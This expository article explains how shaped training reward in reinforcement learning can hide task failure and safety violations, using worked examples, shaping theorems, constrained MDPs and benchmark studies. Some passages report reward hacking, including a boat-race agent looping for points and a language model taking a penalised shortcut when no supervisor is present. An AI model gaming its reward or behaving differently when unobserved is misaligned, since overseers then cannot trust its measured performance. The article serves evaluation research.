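# Separating shaped training reward from task success and safety cost in reinforcement learning evaluation

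## Reward, task success and safety cost as separate measurements

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the *agent*, learns by trial and error to choose actions that lead to a high score. The agent acts on an *environment*, such as a physics simulator, a warehouse or a web browser. At every time step, the agent observes the state of the environment and picks an action. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a number, the *reward*. The agent chooses actions using a *policy*, a rule that links what it observes to what it does. The policy is now usually a neural network, and training adjusts it so that the agent collects more reward. OpenAI's *Part 1*, the opening of an online course on the subject, describes the reward as a number for how good or bad the current state of the world is. In working systems, engineers include much else in that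 number, which causes most of the difficulty in interpreting it afterwards.

Training usually runs in *episodes*. A delivery robot, for example, starts from its dock, works until it arrives or runs out of time, and then starts again. The *return* is the sum of the rewards over one episode. Learning algorithms often discount it by multiplying a reward that arrives $t$ steps into the episode by $\gamma^t$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives an example with $\gamma = 0.99$, in which a reward of 1 at the goal is worth 0.86 to an agent that needs 15 steps and 0.84 to one that needs 17, so discounting favours the quicker route. Training software mostly logs the undiscounted sum. The same run can therefore have two returns, and readers can't tell which one a paper means if it reports only "return".

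### Why engineers add terms to the reward

For a task with a goal, the most faithful reward is one given only when the agent reaches the goal, but it is very hard to learn from. An untrained policy acts more or less at random. If it reaches the goal once in a thousand episodes, the other 999 all have a return of zero, so an episode that nearly succeeded scores the same as one that went in circles. Even in the successful episode, the reward comes after a long chain of actions and doesn't show which of them mattered. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) gives the example of robot manipulation, where success may register only after the arm has reached for an object, grasped it and put it in its place.

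Engineers keep the *task reward* and add *shaping terms* to it, such as small rewards for progress along the way. These terms can greatly affect task success. *Demystifying Reward Design in Reinforcement Learning for Upper Extremity Interaction* (2025) reports experiments with simulated human arms. Policies for a choice-reaction task succeeded less than 25% of the time if their training reward lacked either the bonus for completing the task or the term for distance to the target. With both terms, success was near perfect under all but two of the models of muscular effort. In one configuration with the bonus and an effort penalty but no distance term, the arm never began to move. Moving brought an immediate penalty, and random movement was presumably too unlikely to reach the bonus.

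Penalties enter the sum in the same way, with a minus sign. Take a robot that must reach a door ten metres away without hitting anyone. Its designer pays 4 for reaching the door, adds 1 for every metre gained (and takes back 1 for every metre lost), and subtracts 5 each time the robot hits a person. The 5 is the *penalty weight*. The learner trains on the total, the *shaped reward*, and the training software adds it up episode by episode and plots it as the *logged return*. Here are three possible episodes, undiscounted:

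| What the robot did | Shaped return | Reached the door | People hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the door and hit nobody | 4 + 10 = 14 | yes | 0 |
| Reached the door and hit one person | 4 + 10 − 5 = 9 | yes | 1 |
| Stopped one metre short and hit nobody | 9 | no | 0 |

Anyone who has only the log sees 14, 9 and 9. Behind one of the nines is a collision and behind the other a robot that never arrived, and the two call for quite different repairs. (One family of shaping terms, the potential-based ones, provably leaves the best policy as it was, but these too can change the total.)

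### Success, cost and the budget

The last two columns of the table show measurements that the sum combined into one number. *Task success* is a yes-or-no test of whether an episode achieved the goal, which the evaluator computes from the state of the world, separately from the reward. *SOLE-R1* (2026), a robotics paper in which a video-language model supplies the training reward, keeps the two strictly separate. Its success test reads ground-truth signals from the environment, and neither the policy nor the reward model has access to the result. For each evaluation, the researchers switch off exploration noise and typically run 20 episodes in simulation or 10 on the real robot. The success rate is the share of episodes that met the success condition in at least one time step.

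*Safety cost* is a second signal, never negative, that counts or measures violations of a constraint. In its simplest form, which Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, use by default, it is 1 on any time step with an unsafe interaction and 0 otherwise. The *cost budget* is the largest expected cost per episode that the designer will accept. Put together, these make a *constrained Markov decision process*, a formalism that Ray and colleagues trace to work by Altman in 1999 and propose as the standard one for safe exploration:

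$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\big[\,r_0+\gamma r_1+\dots+\gamma^{T-1}r_{T-1}\ \big|\ \pi\,\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}\big[\,c_0+c_1+\dots+c_{T-1}\ \big|\ \pi\,\big]\le d$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy and $T$ the number of steps in an episode, counted from 0. At step $t$ the agent receives the reward $r_t$ and incurs the safety cost $c_t$; $\gamma$ is the discount factor and $d$ the cost budget. $\mathbb{E}[\,\cdot\mid\pi\,]$ is the average over the episodes that the policy produces, which can vary because the environment and the choice of actions may both be random. The goal is to find the policy with the highest expected return among those whose expected cost stays within the budget. The cost in this version is not discounted, so a collision in the last second counts as much as one in the first. The formula doesn't require $r_t$ to be the task reward alone. If a designer uses the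 shaped reward instead, cost remains separate, but task success is still mixed with shaping.

Ray and colleagues argue for a safety budget instead of a penalty because designers cannot work out, before training, which penalty weight will produce a required level of safety. If the weight is too small, the agent learns unsafe behaviour, and if it is too large, the agent may learn nothing. They add that safety requirements usually have a saturation point, below which reducing the safety cost further no longer makes the system meaningfully safer. The budget marks that point, and a penalty has no equivalent. In the door example, a penalty weight of 5 treats one collision as equivalent to five metres of progress, a trade-off that nobody responsible for the building would have proposed.

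A budget in this form limits only the average cost, so a single episode can far exceed it. A robot that hits nobody in 99 episodes and ten people in the hundredth has a mean cost of 0.1, which satisfies a budget of 0.1. *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) gives the example of a plant that must stay below a maximum temperature. The constraint limits the expected cost over many episodes but does not prohibit any single excursion. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes a further check at run time, which compares the cost of each action with a threshold derived from the remaining budget. A simpler precaution for evaluation is to report the mean cost together with the *violation rate*, the share of episodes that break the constraint, which is 1% for the robot.

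### Which number for which decision

The shaped return shows whether the learner is getting better at optimising the reward its designers gave it. A flat curve points to a bug, a bad learning rate or a reward that is too sparse. The success rate shows whether the agent completes the task, and the safety cost shows whether it stays within the limits. Because the software plots the shaped return by default, people end up using it to judge task success and safety, which it does not measure.

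One of these is the choice of a checkpoint, a copy of the policy saved partway through training. Suppose that at one checkpoint the door robot always stops a metre short, and its mean shaped return is 9. At another, it reaches the door cleanly half the time and otherwise stays where it is, and its mean shaped return is 7. A script that keeps the checkpoint with the highest return will keep the first, even though the robot never reaches the door.

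Comparisons between methods go wrong even more easily, because two methods often train on different rewards. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) compared three rewards for language models that answer questions by searching: one for an exact match with the right answer, one for partial overlap with it (the F1 score), and one that combined F1 with a bonus for correct formatting. In the runs from one random seed, the combined reward had the highest peak during training, 0.358 against 0.314 for F1 alone and 0.216 for exact match. Its peak rate of exact matches during training was the lowest, 20.5% against 21.9% and 21.6%. This happened because a well-formed wrong answer still earned 0.1. With one seed and a spread of 1.4 percentage points, these figures are no evidence that rewarding format makes answers worse, but they show that a reward two-thirds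 higher than the one for exact match can come with no more correct answers. The paper therefore ranks its methods by exact match on questions held out from training.

Task success can be as misleading as the return when deciding whether to deploy, the decision with the most at stake. *NormGym* (2026) tests whether agents follow norms while they pursue goals on a map. Adding a dense reward for progress more than tripled task success on familiar layouts, from 10.7% to 39.0% for a plain feed-forward network and from 16.0% to 54.7% for a convolutional one. This measure gives half credit for achieving one goal out of two. *Joint success*, generally defined as the share of episodes that achieve the goal without any violation, did not consistently improve, even though penalties for collisions and broken norms were active throughout.

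### The AI Safety Gridworlds

According to Bahrpeyma, researchers who study shaping conventionally train an agent on the task reward plus a shaping term, but evaluate it on the task reward alone. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) also separates the task reward from the measure used for evaluation. The paper, from DeepMind, presents a suite of small environments, on grids of at most ten by ten cells, that illustrate eight safety problems. Each environment has a reward function $R$, which the agent observes and learns from, and a performance function $R^*$, which the agent never observes. Both assign a number to each state and action, but $R^*$ captures what the designers wanted and is used only for scoring. Leike and colleagues call a problem a robustness problem if the two functions are identical, since the challenge is to earn the reward under awkward conditions.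 They call it a specification problem if the functions differ, because the reward then leaves out something the designers cared about.

The boat race is the clearest example of a specification problem. The agent is supposed to sail clockwise around a small track. It receives a reward of 3 each time it enters an arrow tile in the direction of the arrow, and a penalty of 1 per time step. The performance function measures only net clockwise motion around the track. An agent that repeatedly steps onto an arrow tile and back off it earns 3 on every second move. Over a 100-step episode it gains about 150 and loses 100, for a return of about 50. Sailing laps would earn the same return, but this agent makes no net progress around the track.

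Leike and colleagues trained two standard learning algorithms of the time, A2C and Rainbow, for a million time steps each from 20 random seeds. They discarded the worst quarter of the runs and plotted return and performance side by side. In the boat race and three other specification problems, both algorithms reached high reward but scored poorly on performance, so someone who saw only the return plots would have reported success.

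Leike and colleagues acknowledge that it may seem unfair to score an agent on a function it cannot see. They reply that the mismatch is deliberate, because designers of real systems often write down a reward that misses part of what they want. They also say that the algorithms are not to blame for performing poorly, since they were not designed for such problems. The objection matters little for evaluation, because a hidden score can be the right test of a policy that somebody intends to use even if it is an unfair way to judge the learning algorithm.

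Researchers have also applied this separation to language models. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, turned the gridworlds into text and reported observed and hidden reward separately. In the absent supervisor gridworld, taking a shortcut to the goal carries a penalty of 30. The observed reward includes this penalty only when a supervisor is present, which is in half the episodes on average, while the hidden reward always includes it. GPT-5-mini averaged 28.09 on observed reward and 13.39 on hidden reward. The gap of 14.7 is very close to the 15 expected from a policy that takes the shortcut in every episode. The prompts did not state the goals or the rewards, so some of what the paper calls reward hacking may be ignorance of the task. When Çağatan and Zhao told one model to complete laps in the boat race, its hidden reward rose from −9.06 to 21.96, still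 less than half of what the best model scored without that instruction. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) reuses five of the gridworlds in a similar way and adds text scenarios closer to office work, such as a database migration.

Although useful, $R^*$ combines task performance and safety in a single number. Leike and colleagues note that an agent that does nothing, and is therefore safe in these environments, can score lower than one that reaches the goal dangerously. A low $R^*$ does not show whether the agent was idle or reckless. Measuring task success and safety separately requires a success test and a cost signal. Safety Gym, a benchmark by Ray and colleagues, provides the cost signal at every time step, although the reward in its standard tasks still includes a bonus for progress.

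## When a shaped return ranks policies wrongly

Adding a progress bonus to the reward, as Safety Gym's standard tasks do, can leave the ranking of policies unchanged. A 1999 theorem guarantees this for one form of shaping, but only under certain conditions. The returns in an ordinary training log don't meet one of these conditions because they are undiscounted.

### Potential-based shaping

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, start from a *potential*, a function $\Phi$ that assigns a number to every state. Designers usually give a higher potential to states nearer the goal, but the theorem holds for any choice. When the agent moves from state $s$ to state $s'$, it receives the task reward plus the shaping term

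$$F(s,s')=\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

Shaping of this form is called *potential-based*. Ng and colleagues proved that it leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged. They also proved that, without further assumptions about the environment, any change to the reward other than potential-based shaping or positive rescaling can lead to a policy that is suboptimal for the task.

The reason is easiest to see over a whole episode. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, adds up the discounted shaping terms from the first state $s_0$ to the last state $s_T$:

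$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\big(\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big)=\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)$$

The potential of each state between the first and last appears twice in the sum, with a plus sign when the agent enters the state and a minus sign when it leaves. Both terms have the same discount factor, so they cancel. If the last state has a potential of zero, shaping changes the episode's discounted return by exactly $-\Phi(s_0)$. The agent has no influence on where it starts, so every policy's expected return shifts by the same amount, and neither the ranking of policies nor the gaps between them change.

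The slides Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, prepared on the 1999 paper set out a proof that works state by state. Let $Q^*(s,a)$ be the highest expected discounted return the agent can get after taking action $a$ in state $s$. It satisfies the Bellman equation, by which the value of an action is the expected immediate reward plus $\gamma$ times the value of the best action in the next state:

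$$Q^*(s,a)=\mathbb{E}\big[r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q^*(s',a')\big]$$

Subtract $\Phi(s)$ from both sides, then add and subtract $\gamma\Phi(s')$ inside the expectation:

$$Q^*(s,a)-\Phi(s)=\mathbb{E}\Big[r+F(s,s')+\gamma\max_{a'}\big(Q^*(s',a')-\Phi(s')\big)\Big]$$

This is the Bellman equation of the shaped problem, and its solution is $Q^*-\Phi$. Since $\Phi(s)$ is the same for every action in a state, the best action doesn't change. Klassen adds that the values of any policy shift by the same amount, so near-optimal policies also stay near-optimal.

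The constrained problem is equally unaffected if the designer keeps the safety cost as a separate signal. The costs alone determine which policies stay within the budget, and the expected returns of those policies all shift together. (A penalty for violations inside the reward is a different case, because the theorem then preserves whatever trade-off the penalty weight has set.)

The condition on the last state matters because the agent's actions determine where an episode ends. Grześ gives an example in which the agent starts in a state with a potential of zero and can step into either of two end states. The first has a task reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the second has a task reward of 100 and a potential of 10. With $\gamma=0.99$, the shaped reward is 990 for the first and 109.9 for the second, so the agent learns to pick the first. The same happens for any $\gamma$ above 10/99.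 Grześ had earlier proposed omitting the shaping term on the final step, but this doesn't solve the problem, because the same gap in potential can lie one step earlier. He later set the potential to zero in whatever state an episode stops, even if it stops only because time has run out. The same state can keep its usual potential in episodes that pass through it.

The scores of the door robot's two checkpoints had this fault. The reward added 1 for each metre the robot moved towards the door and subtracted 1 for each metre it moved away, which is potential-based shaping without discounting, with minus the distance to the door as the potential. But the checkpoint that stopped a metre short ended its episodes at a potential of −1 and averaged 9, while the one that reached the door half the time averaged 7. If the potential is set to zero at the end of every episode, the last step also adds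 the remaining distance to the reward. The shaping reward then totals 10 in each episode, the averages become 10 and 12, and the better checkpoint ranks first.

### The undiscounted log

The theorem is about discounted returns. The shaping term has $\gamma$ built into it, so when the training software adds up the rewards without discounting, the potentials no longer cancel:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\big(\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big)=\gamma\,\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)-(1-\gamma)\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\Phi(s_t)$$

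The last term depends on the path because every state the agent passes through contributes $-(1-\gamma)$ times its potential. With $\gamma=0.99$, each contribution is only one per cent of the state's potential, but over a thousand steps they add up to about ten times the average potential.

For example, an agent might start 10 metres from its goal and receive a task reward of 1 on arrival. The potential is minus the distance to the goal in metres, and $\gamma$ is 0.99. If the agent stands still, it receives a shaping reward of $0.99\times(-10)+10=0.1$ at each step. If it walks to the goal at one metre per step, its ten shaping rewards add up to 10.45, and the task reward brings the total to 11.45.

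| | Stands still for 1,000 steps | Walks to the goal in 10 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Logged return (undiscounted) | 100 | 11.45 |
| Discounted return | about 10.0 | about 10.9 |
| Reached the goal | no | yes |

The discounted returns rank the two policies correctly, and they differ by the task reward, which discounting reduces to 0.91. In the log, the idle agent scores almost nine times as much as the successful one, which it overtakes after only 115 steps of standing still. The learner is working correctly, since it maximises the discounted return, which is higher for walking. But as it learns to walk, its logged return falls from 100 to about 11, and an engineer watching that curve might well stop the run.

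Setting the potential to zero at the time limit, as Grześ requires, makes this slightly worse, because the idle agent then receives 10 on its last step and ends with a shaped return of 109.9.

The error can also go the other way. Suppose the designer uses ten minus the distance as the potential, again set to zero at the end of the episode. The added constant doesn't change which policy is best, but the idle agent now logs 0. An agent that walks to within a metre of the goal, waits there for 100 steps and then goes in logs −8.45, even though it succeeds. With discounting, its return is about 0.33, against 0 for the idle agent, so the two are again ranked correctly. Nobody can therefore correct a shaped log with a rule of thumb such as "idling inflates it" without checking where the designer set the zero of the potential.

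Discounting the logged rewards would fix these examples, but only for policies with the same potential and the same distribution of starting states. Klassen's slides describe an undiscounted grid task in which each step has a reward of −1 and the agent has to reach the opposite corner. A move goes in the intended direction with probability 0.8 and in a random direction otherwise. The experiments used two potentials. One was minus the number of rows and columns still to cross, divided by 0.8, and the other was half of that. On a ten-by-ten grid the agent has 18 rows and columns to cross, so the full potential at the start is −22.5. A policy that needs 25 steps on average then has a return of −25 without shaping, −13.75 with the half potential and −2.5 with the full one. Someone comparing these returns across papers would see a large improvement even though the policy is the same.

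### Bonuses outside the theorem

The best-known failure of shaping comes from *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (Randløv and Alstrøm, 1998), in which an agent had to both keep a simulated bicycle upright and ride it to a particular place. In their first experiments, as Klassen quotes them, Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded the agent for heading towards the goal but did not penalise it for heading away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, collecting the reward on the part of each circle that led towards the goal. Ng and colleagues attribute some well-known "bugs" of this kind to shaping that is not potential-based.

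Klassen reduces the problem to four positions in a row with a goal beyond the last. Each move before the goal subtracts 1 from the return, the move into the goal adds 100, and the designer adds a bonus of 3 for each forward move before the goal. Going straight to the goal then brings $2+2+2+100=106$. Stepping forward and back brings $2-1=1$, and the agent can repeat this until the episode ends. A thousand such moves bring 500, more than the return for reaching the goal directly. A potential that rises by 3 from each position to the next would also subtract 3 for each step back, so each loop would lose 2, the same as without shaping.

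Whether the learner itself prefers endless shuttling depends on the discount factor. At $\gamma=0.99$, shuttling is worth about 51 and the direct route about 103, so a learner that maximises the discounted return should still head for the goal, even though the undiscounted returns in the log would be 500 for shuttling and 106 for the direct route. At $\gamma=0.999$, shuttling is worth about 500 and the learner prefers it. Discounting the logged returns then no longer helps, because maximising the reward itself leads to the wrong behaviour.

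Designers can prevent the loop by taking the bonus back when the agent moves away from the goal. In Safety-Gymnasium's *Goal*, a set of environments based on Safety Gym, the distance reward at each time step is a constant times how much closer the agent has moved to the goal since the previous step, so it is negative when the agent moves away. Without discounting, and as long as the goal stays in place, these terms add up to the constant times the net reduction in distance, whatever path the agent took. That makes them easier to read in a log than shaping terms with $\gamma$ built in. They still reward the agent for getting close to the goal, even if it never reaches it. The theorem also no longer covers a learner that discounts, because the penalty for moving away comes later than the bonus and is discounted more.

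*ELLA* (Mirchandani, Karamcheti and Sadigh, 2021) instead takes the bonuses back at the end of a successful episode. Its agents follow written instructions in a gridworld, such as putting a red ball next to a green key, and earn a bonus $\lambda$ for completing simpler tasks on the way, such as going to the red ball. An agent can earn the bonus for each simple task at most once per episode, so it can't collect more by repeating the task. When the agent completes the instruction, *ELLA* subtracts all the bonuses from the final reward, scaled up to offset discounting, so that a successful episode has the same discounted return with shaping as without.

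Failed episodes keep their bonuses. Deducting them there too would preserve the best policy, but every failure would then have a return of zero, and Mirchandani and colleagues expected this to cost much of the gain in learning speed. They limit the size of the bonus instead:

$$\lambda<\frac{\gamma^H r_H}{|\mathcal{G}_\ell|}$$

Here $H$ is the maximum length of an episode, $r_H$ the reward for succeeding at the last moment and $|\mathcal{G}_\ell|$ the number of simple tasks. A successful episode will have a higher return than a failed one, even one that collects every bonus, but average returns over many episodes can still rank policies wrongly. A policy that always fails after collecting a few bonuses may have a higher average return than one that succeeds very rarely and otherwise collects nothing. This risk grows with $\lambda$, and researchers have a reason to raise $\lambda$ because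 Mirchandani and colleagues found that larger values within a feasible range can speed up learning.

### Rewards tuned by trial and error

Most rewards don't come with a bound or a theorem. In 2023, Booth, Knox and colleagues, in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, asked 24 expert practitioners how they had designed their latest reward function, and 92% said by trial and error. To study the effects, they used a small gridworld called Hungry Thirsty, with food in one corner and water in another. An episode lasts 200 steps. The agent can eat only at the food and only when it isn't thirsty, and on each step it becomes thirsty with a probability of 0.1. True performance is the number of steps on which the agent is not hungry. A designer sets four rewards, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

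Booth and colleagues tried nine values for each number and dropped combinations that were obviously wrong, which left 5,196 reward functions. For each function in every setting, they trained ten agents for 2,000 episodes with Q-learning, a simple algorithm that keeps a running estimate of the return for each action in each state. They then ranked the reward functions by the true measure, summed over all of training.

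The rankings barely correlated between settings. Booth and colleagues compared them with Kendall's tau, a rank correlation that is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. It was 0.07 between discount factors of 0.99 and 0.8, and 0.11 between two learning rates. One reward function gave the agent a reward of 0.1 when it was neither hungry nor thirsty and −1 otherwise. Over 1,000 repeated runs, the bounds on this function's mean score were roughly 5,000 to 20,000 with a discount factor of 0.99 and 87,000 to 102,000 with 0.8, out of a possible 400,000.

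A second experiment trained agents on 107 reward functions with Q-learning and three neural-network algorithms, PPO, A2C and DDQN. Of the six pairs of algorithms, only PPO and A2C had a correlation above 0.2. For both, the best reward function was the true measure, with no shaping.

Part of this may be noise, since averages over ten runs are uncertain and uncertainty alone pushes a rank correlation towards zero. The score also counts performance during training, so a reward that leads to slow learning but an excellent final policy ranks low. Still, the repeated runs make it hard to dismiss the effect altogether. It also makes comparisons between algorithms unfair, because a rival trained on a reward tuned for another algorithm starts at a disadvantage. Booth and colleagues make the same point about ablations, in which researchers remove a component to see whether it helps. Performance may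 drop simply because the researchers tuned the reward with that component in place.

Booth and colleagues then gave 30 people with reinforcement learning experience, most of them graduate students, an hour to train the best agent they could. Of these, 97% shaped the reward, although every available algorithm could learn from the true measure alone. The researchers computed a near-optimal policy for each submitted reward and checked whether it scored as well on the true measure as the policy for the unshaped reward. With food and water in adjacent corners, 83% of the rewards passed. With food and water in opposite corners, only 47% passed, so 53% failed to encode the task in general.

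One participant set the reward to 1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, which they considered the best state, and to −1 for being both. They ranked the other two states in between, with 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty. Each value makes sense for a single moment, but when the rewards are added up over an episode, the optimal policy is to stay at the water and drink forever. An agent that does this can get a return of up to 60 without ever eating. Of the participants, 83% weighed up states in this way, and only 30% mentioned how rewards accumulate.

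The study also reports that 68% of experts overfitted their reward to their choice of algorithm or settings, but this figure needs more caution. It covers only the 22 participants who had tried several rewards and submitted one that was valid in the easy layout. Booth and colleagues retrained agents on all of each participant's rewards with three standard algorithms. They counted overfitting if, with at least one algorithm, a discarded reward beat the submitted one by 20,000 over 5,000 episodes, which is a margin of four steps in 200. The test also did not use the algorithm and settings the participant had chosen. The finding about invalid rewards doesn't depend on such a threshold, though it too comes from a single gridworld.

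### Rewards that change

Returns on the same benchmark may not be comparable even when every research group uses the supplied reward unchanged. Meta-World, a widely used suite of 50 simulated tasks for a robot arm, has had two sets of shaped rewards. *Meta-World+* (McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues, 2025) reports that the second set (V2) overwrote the first (V1) at some point, one of several undocumented changes. In the task of picking up an object and placing it at a target, V1 gives a reward of around 1,200 per time step once the arm succeeds, while V2 gives 10. McLean and colleagues warn that results from the two versions are not comparable.

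The benchmark's own metric is the success rate, which at least has the same unit in both versions. Yet the change distorted that as well, because agents learn better from V2. McLean and colleagues retrained several methods on both sets of rewards, with ten random seeds each. These are the success rates, in per cent, for two of them, Soft Modularization (SM) and Mixture of Orthogonal Experts (MOORE):

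| Method and number of tasks | As published | Retrained on V1 | Retrained on V2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SM, 10 tasks | 71.8 | 71.4 | 84.9 |
| MOORE, 10 tasks | 88.7 | 61.4 | 83.2 |
| SM, 50 tasks | 61.0 | 60.6 | 65.8 |
| MOORE, 50 tasks | 72.9 | 61.2 | 65.3 |

In the published comparison, MOORE leads by 17 points on ten tasks. Its figure came from V2, while SM's is almost exactly what SM reaches on V1. When both methods train on the same reward, SM leads on ten tasks with either version, and the two are about level on fifty. Some published numbers differed from what McLean and colleagues got when they retrained the methods, even on V2, so implementation differences may also contribute. *Context Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Neuromodulation* (2021) had already attributed the gap between its baselines and those of the original Meta-World paper to the rewritten rewards, though it noted that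 better tuning might also have improved its baselines.

In other systems the reward changes during a single run. Bahrpeyma compares twelve families of methods that adapt the reward as the agent learns, including some that derive the potential from the agent's own estimates of future return. The established guarantee covers a fixed potential. If the potential changes, so does the offset $-\Phi(s_0)$, and even a correctly discounted curve mixes progress at the task with changes in the offset. Klassen notes that a potential equal to the best achievable return from each state would make the best policy's shaped return exactly zero. A learned potential that approaches this one therefore pulls the curve towards zero while the agent improves, so a flat curve near zero could come from an agent that has mastered the task or from one that has learned nothing.

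The usual practice of evaluating on the task reward alone matters even more with adaptive methods, particularly those that replace the task reward, because their logged total doesn't include it. Comparing policies then requires a measure from outside the training reward, such as the success rate, taken at the same checkpoints as the shaped return. If the shaped return rises and the success rate doesn't, the agent is getting better at earning the shaped reward but not at the task.

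## How a combined return hides constraint violations

Plotting the success rate beside the shaped return shows whether the agent does its task, but not how often it breaks a safety limit. Even if the reward includes a penalty for violations, the total return doesn't show how often they occur. For example, two of the door robot's episodes had a return of 9, but only one included a collision.

### Collisions offset by deliveries

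Consider a delivery robot in a 20-metre corridor. It earns 1 for every metre it covers and 10 for delivering its parcel, and it loses 2 for every collision. When a run fails, the robot covers only 10 metres. These are the averages for two policies, without discounting:

| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes with a delivery | 70% | 90% |
| Collisions per episode | 0.1 | 1.5 |
| Reward for distance | 17 | 19 |
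| Reward for deliveries | 7 | 9 |
| Collision penalty | −0.2 | −3 |
| Mean return | 23.8 | 25.0 |

Policy B collides fifteen times as often and still ranks first, because its extra distance and deliveries add 4 points while its extra collisions subtract only 2.8. Under this reward, turning a failed run into a delivery adds 20 points (for ten more metres and the delivery itself), enough to offset ten collisions.

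With a delivery rate $p$ and an average of $c$ collisions per episode, the mean return is $10+20p-2c$. A return of 25.0 could also come from a robot that delivers 75% of the time and never collides, or from one that always delivers but averages 2.5 collisions per episode.

The penalty weight determines which policy ranks first. With a weight of $w$, policy A has a mean return of $24-0.1w$ and policy B has a mean return of $28-1.5w$. These are equal at $w=4/1.4\approx2.86$, so a weight of 3 instead of 2 would have reversed the ranking on the same episodes. A cost budget of 0.2 collisions per episode would rule out policy B at any weight.

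### A penalty weight that changes during training

In many systems the weight doesn't stay fixed. *Lagrangian* methods, a common way to train under a constraint, use a multiplier that adapts during training. *Position* (2025), a paper that argues for constraints over fixed penalties in deep learning, describes them as the constrained approach closest to a fixed penalty. The usual update is

$$\lambda\leftarrow\max\big(0,\ \lambda+\beta\,(C-d)\big)$$

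where $\lambda$ is the multiplier, $C$ the measured cost per episode, $d$ the cost budget and $\beta$ a step size. The multiplier rises while the cost is over budget and falls while it is under.

Some training code logs the reward minus $\lambda$ times the cost, where $\lambda$ is a multiplier that rises while the cost is over budget. Suppose an agent's cost stays at 25 per episode against a budget of 20, and the step size for $\lambda$ is 0.01. Each update adds 0.05 to $\lambda$, so it goes from 0.1 to 1 in 18 updates. The penalty grows from 2.5 to 25, and the logged return drops by 22.5 even though the agent's behavior hasn't changed. If the agent then cut its cost to 20 while earning the same reward, the logged return would still be 17.5 lower than at the start, so the agent would look worse despite being safer.

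Once the cost is below the budget, the multiplier shrinks and the penalised return curve climbs even if behaviour doesn't change. If the multiplier reaches zero, violations no longer affect the curve. Anyone comparing checkpoints should plot the unpenalised return and the cost separately, because the penalised return puts a different weight on cost at each checkpoint.

### Episodes that end at the first violation

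Many environments end the episode when the agent crashes, which can make crashing the better option. Suppose an agent loses 0.1 per time step and has 200 steps left. If it crashes, it loses 5. If it carries on, it loses 20, so carrying on is better only if finishing the task brings more than 15. With a discount factor of 0.99, the loss over the remaining steps falls to about 8.7, but crashing is still better than carrying on without finishing the task. The return would then rise as the agent learned to crash early.

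Under at least one published reward, a car that crashed moments after starting would get a much higher return than one that never moved. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) reconstructs this reward from a 2020 motion-planning paper by Wang and colleagues. A car that stays parked until the six-minute time limit has a return of −3,711.2, mostly because the reward penalises every second spent below the desired speed. A collision subtracts 50 and ends the episode, which also ends the speed penalty.

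Ending the episode at the first crash also caps the collision count at one per episode. If one robot crashes after 10 metres on average and another after a kilometre, both can have one collision per episode and a violation rate of 100%. Per kilometre, the first has 100 collisions and the second has one. *Formal Language Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Quint, Xu and colleagues, 2019) reports violations per 100 steps for Atari agents, which makes episodes of different lengths comparable.

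### Clipped penalties

Training code often clips each reward to a fixed range such as −1 to 1, a practice that goes back to Atari agents. Clipping removes differences in severity between penalties that fall outside the range. For example, LeTS-Drive, a 2019 system for driving through crowds, has a penalty of $1000\,(v^2+0.5)$ for hitting a pedestrian or an obstacle, where $v$ is the speed in metres per second. The penalty is 1,500 at 1 metre per second and 100,500 at 10 metres per second. Knox and colleagues don't report that LeTS-Drive clipped its reward, but clipping at −1 would reduce both penalties to 1, the same as the penalty for ten time steps at the system's usual 0.1 per step.

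Clipping the sum of the terms, rather than each term, makes violations even harder to detect. On a step where the delivery robot gains a metre and hits one person, its reward is 1 − 2 = −1. If it hits three people, its reward is 1 − 6 = −5, which is clipped to −1, so a log of clipped rewards shows the same value in both cases.

### The crash rates that driving rewards accept

Knox and colleagues looked for such problems in the autonomous driving literature. They reviewed 19 papers and studied ten closely, usually with help from the papers' authors. For nine of the ten, they could estimate the undiscounted return of three trips: one that reaches its destination, one that goes well until the car crashes halfway, and one in which the car stays parked.

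Seven of the nine rewards gave the trip with the crash a higher return than the parked car. One of the seven came from the paper that introduced CARLA, a widely used driving simulator. It gives 1 per metre of progress, so on a one-kilometre trip, crashing halfway has a return of 501 and staying parked has a return of 0. The crash itself lowers the return by about 2, nearly all of it because the car has left its lane. According to Knox and colleagues, the reward measures collision damage on a scale from 0 to 1 and weights it by 0.00002, so total damage cancels only the reward for a fiftieth of a millimetre of progress.

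For the other two rewards, they worked out how many crashes the reward would tolerate before it favoured leaving the car parked. Write $G$ for the return of a trip, and let $p$ be the share of trips that succeed, with all others ending in a crash halfway. The reward is indifferent between driving and staying parked when

$$G_{\text{parked}}=p\,G_{\text{success}}+(1-p)\,G_{\text{crash}}$$

Rearranged, this gives the number of successful trips per crash:

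$$\frac{p}{1-p}=\frac{G_{\text{parked}}-G_{\text{crash}}}{G_{\text{success}}-G_{\text{parked}}}$$

The trip with the crash adds another half of the route. Multiplying by the length of the route $L$ gives the distance per collision:

$$\text{km per collision}=\Big(\frac{p}{1-p}+0.5\Big)\times L$$

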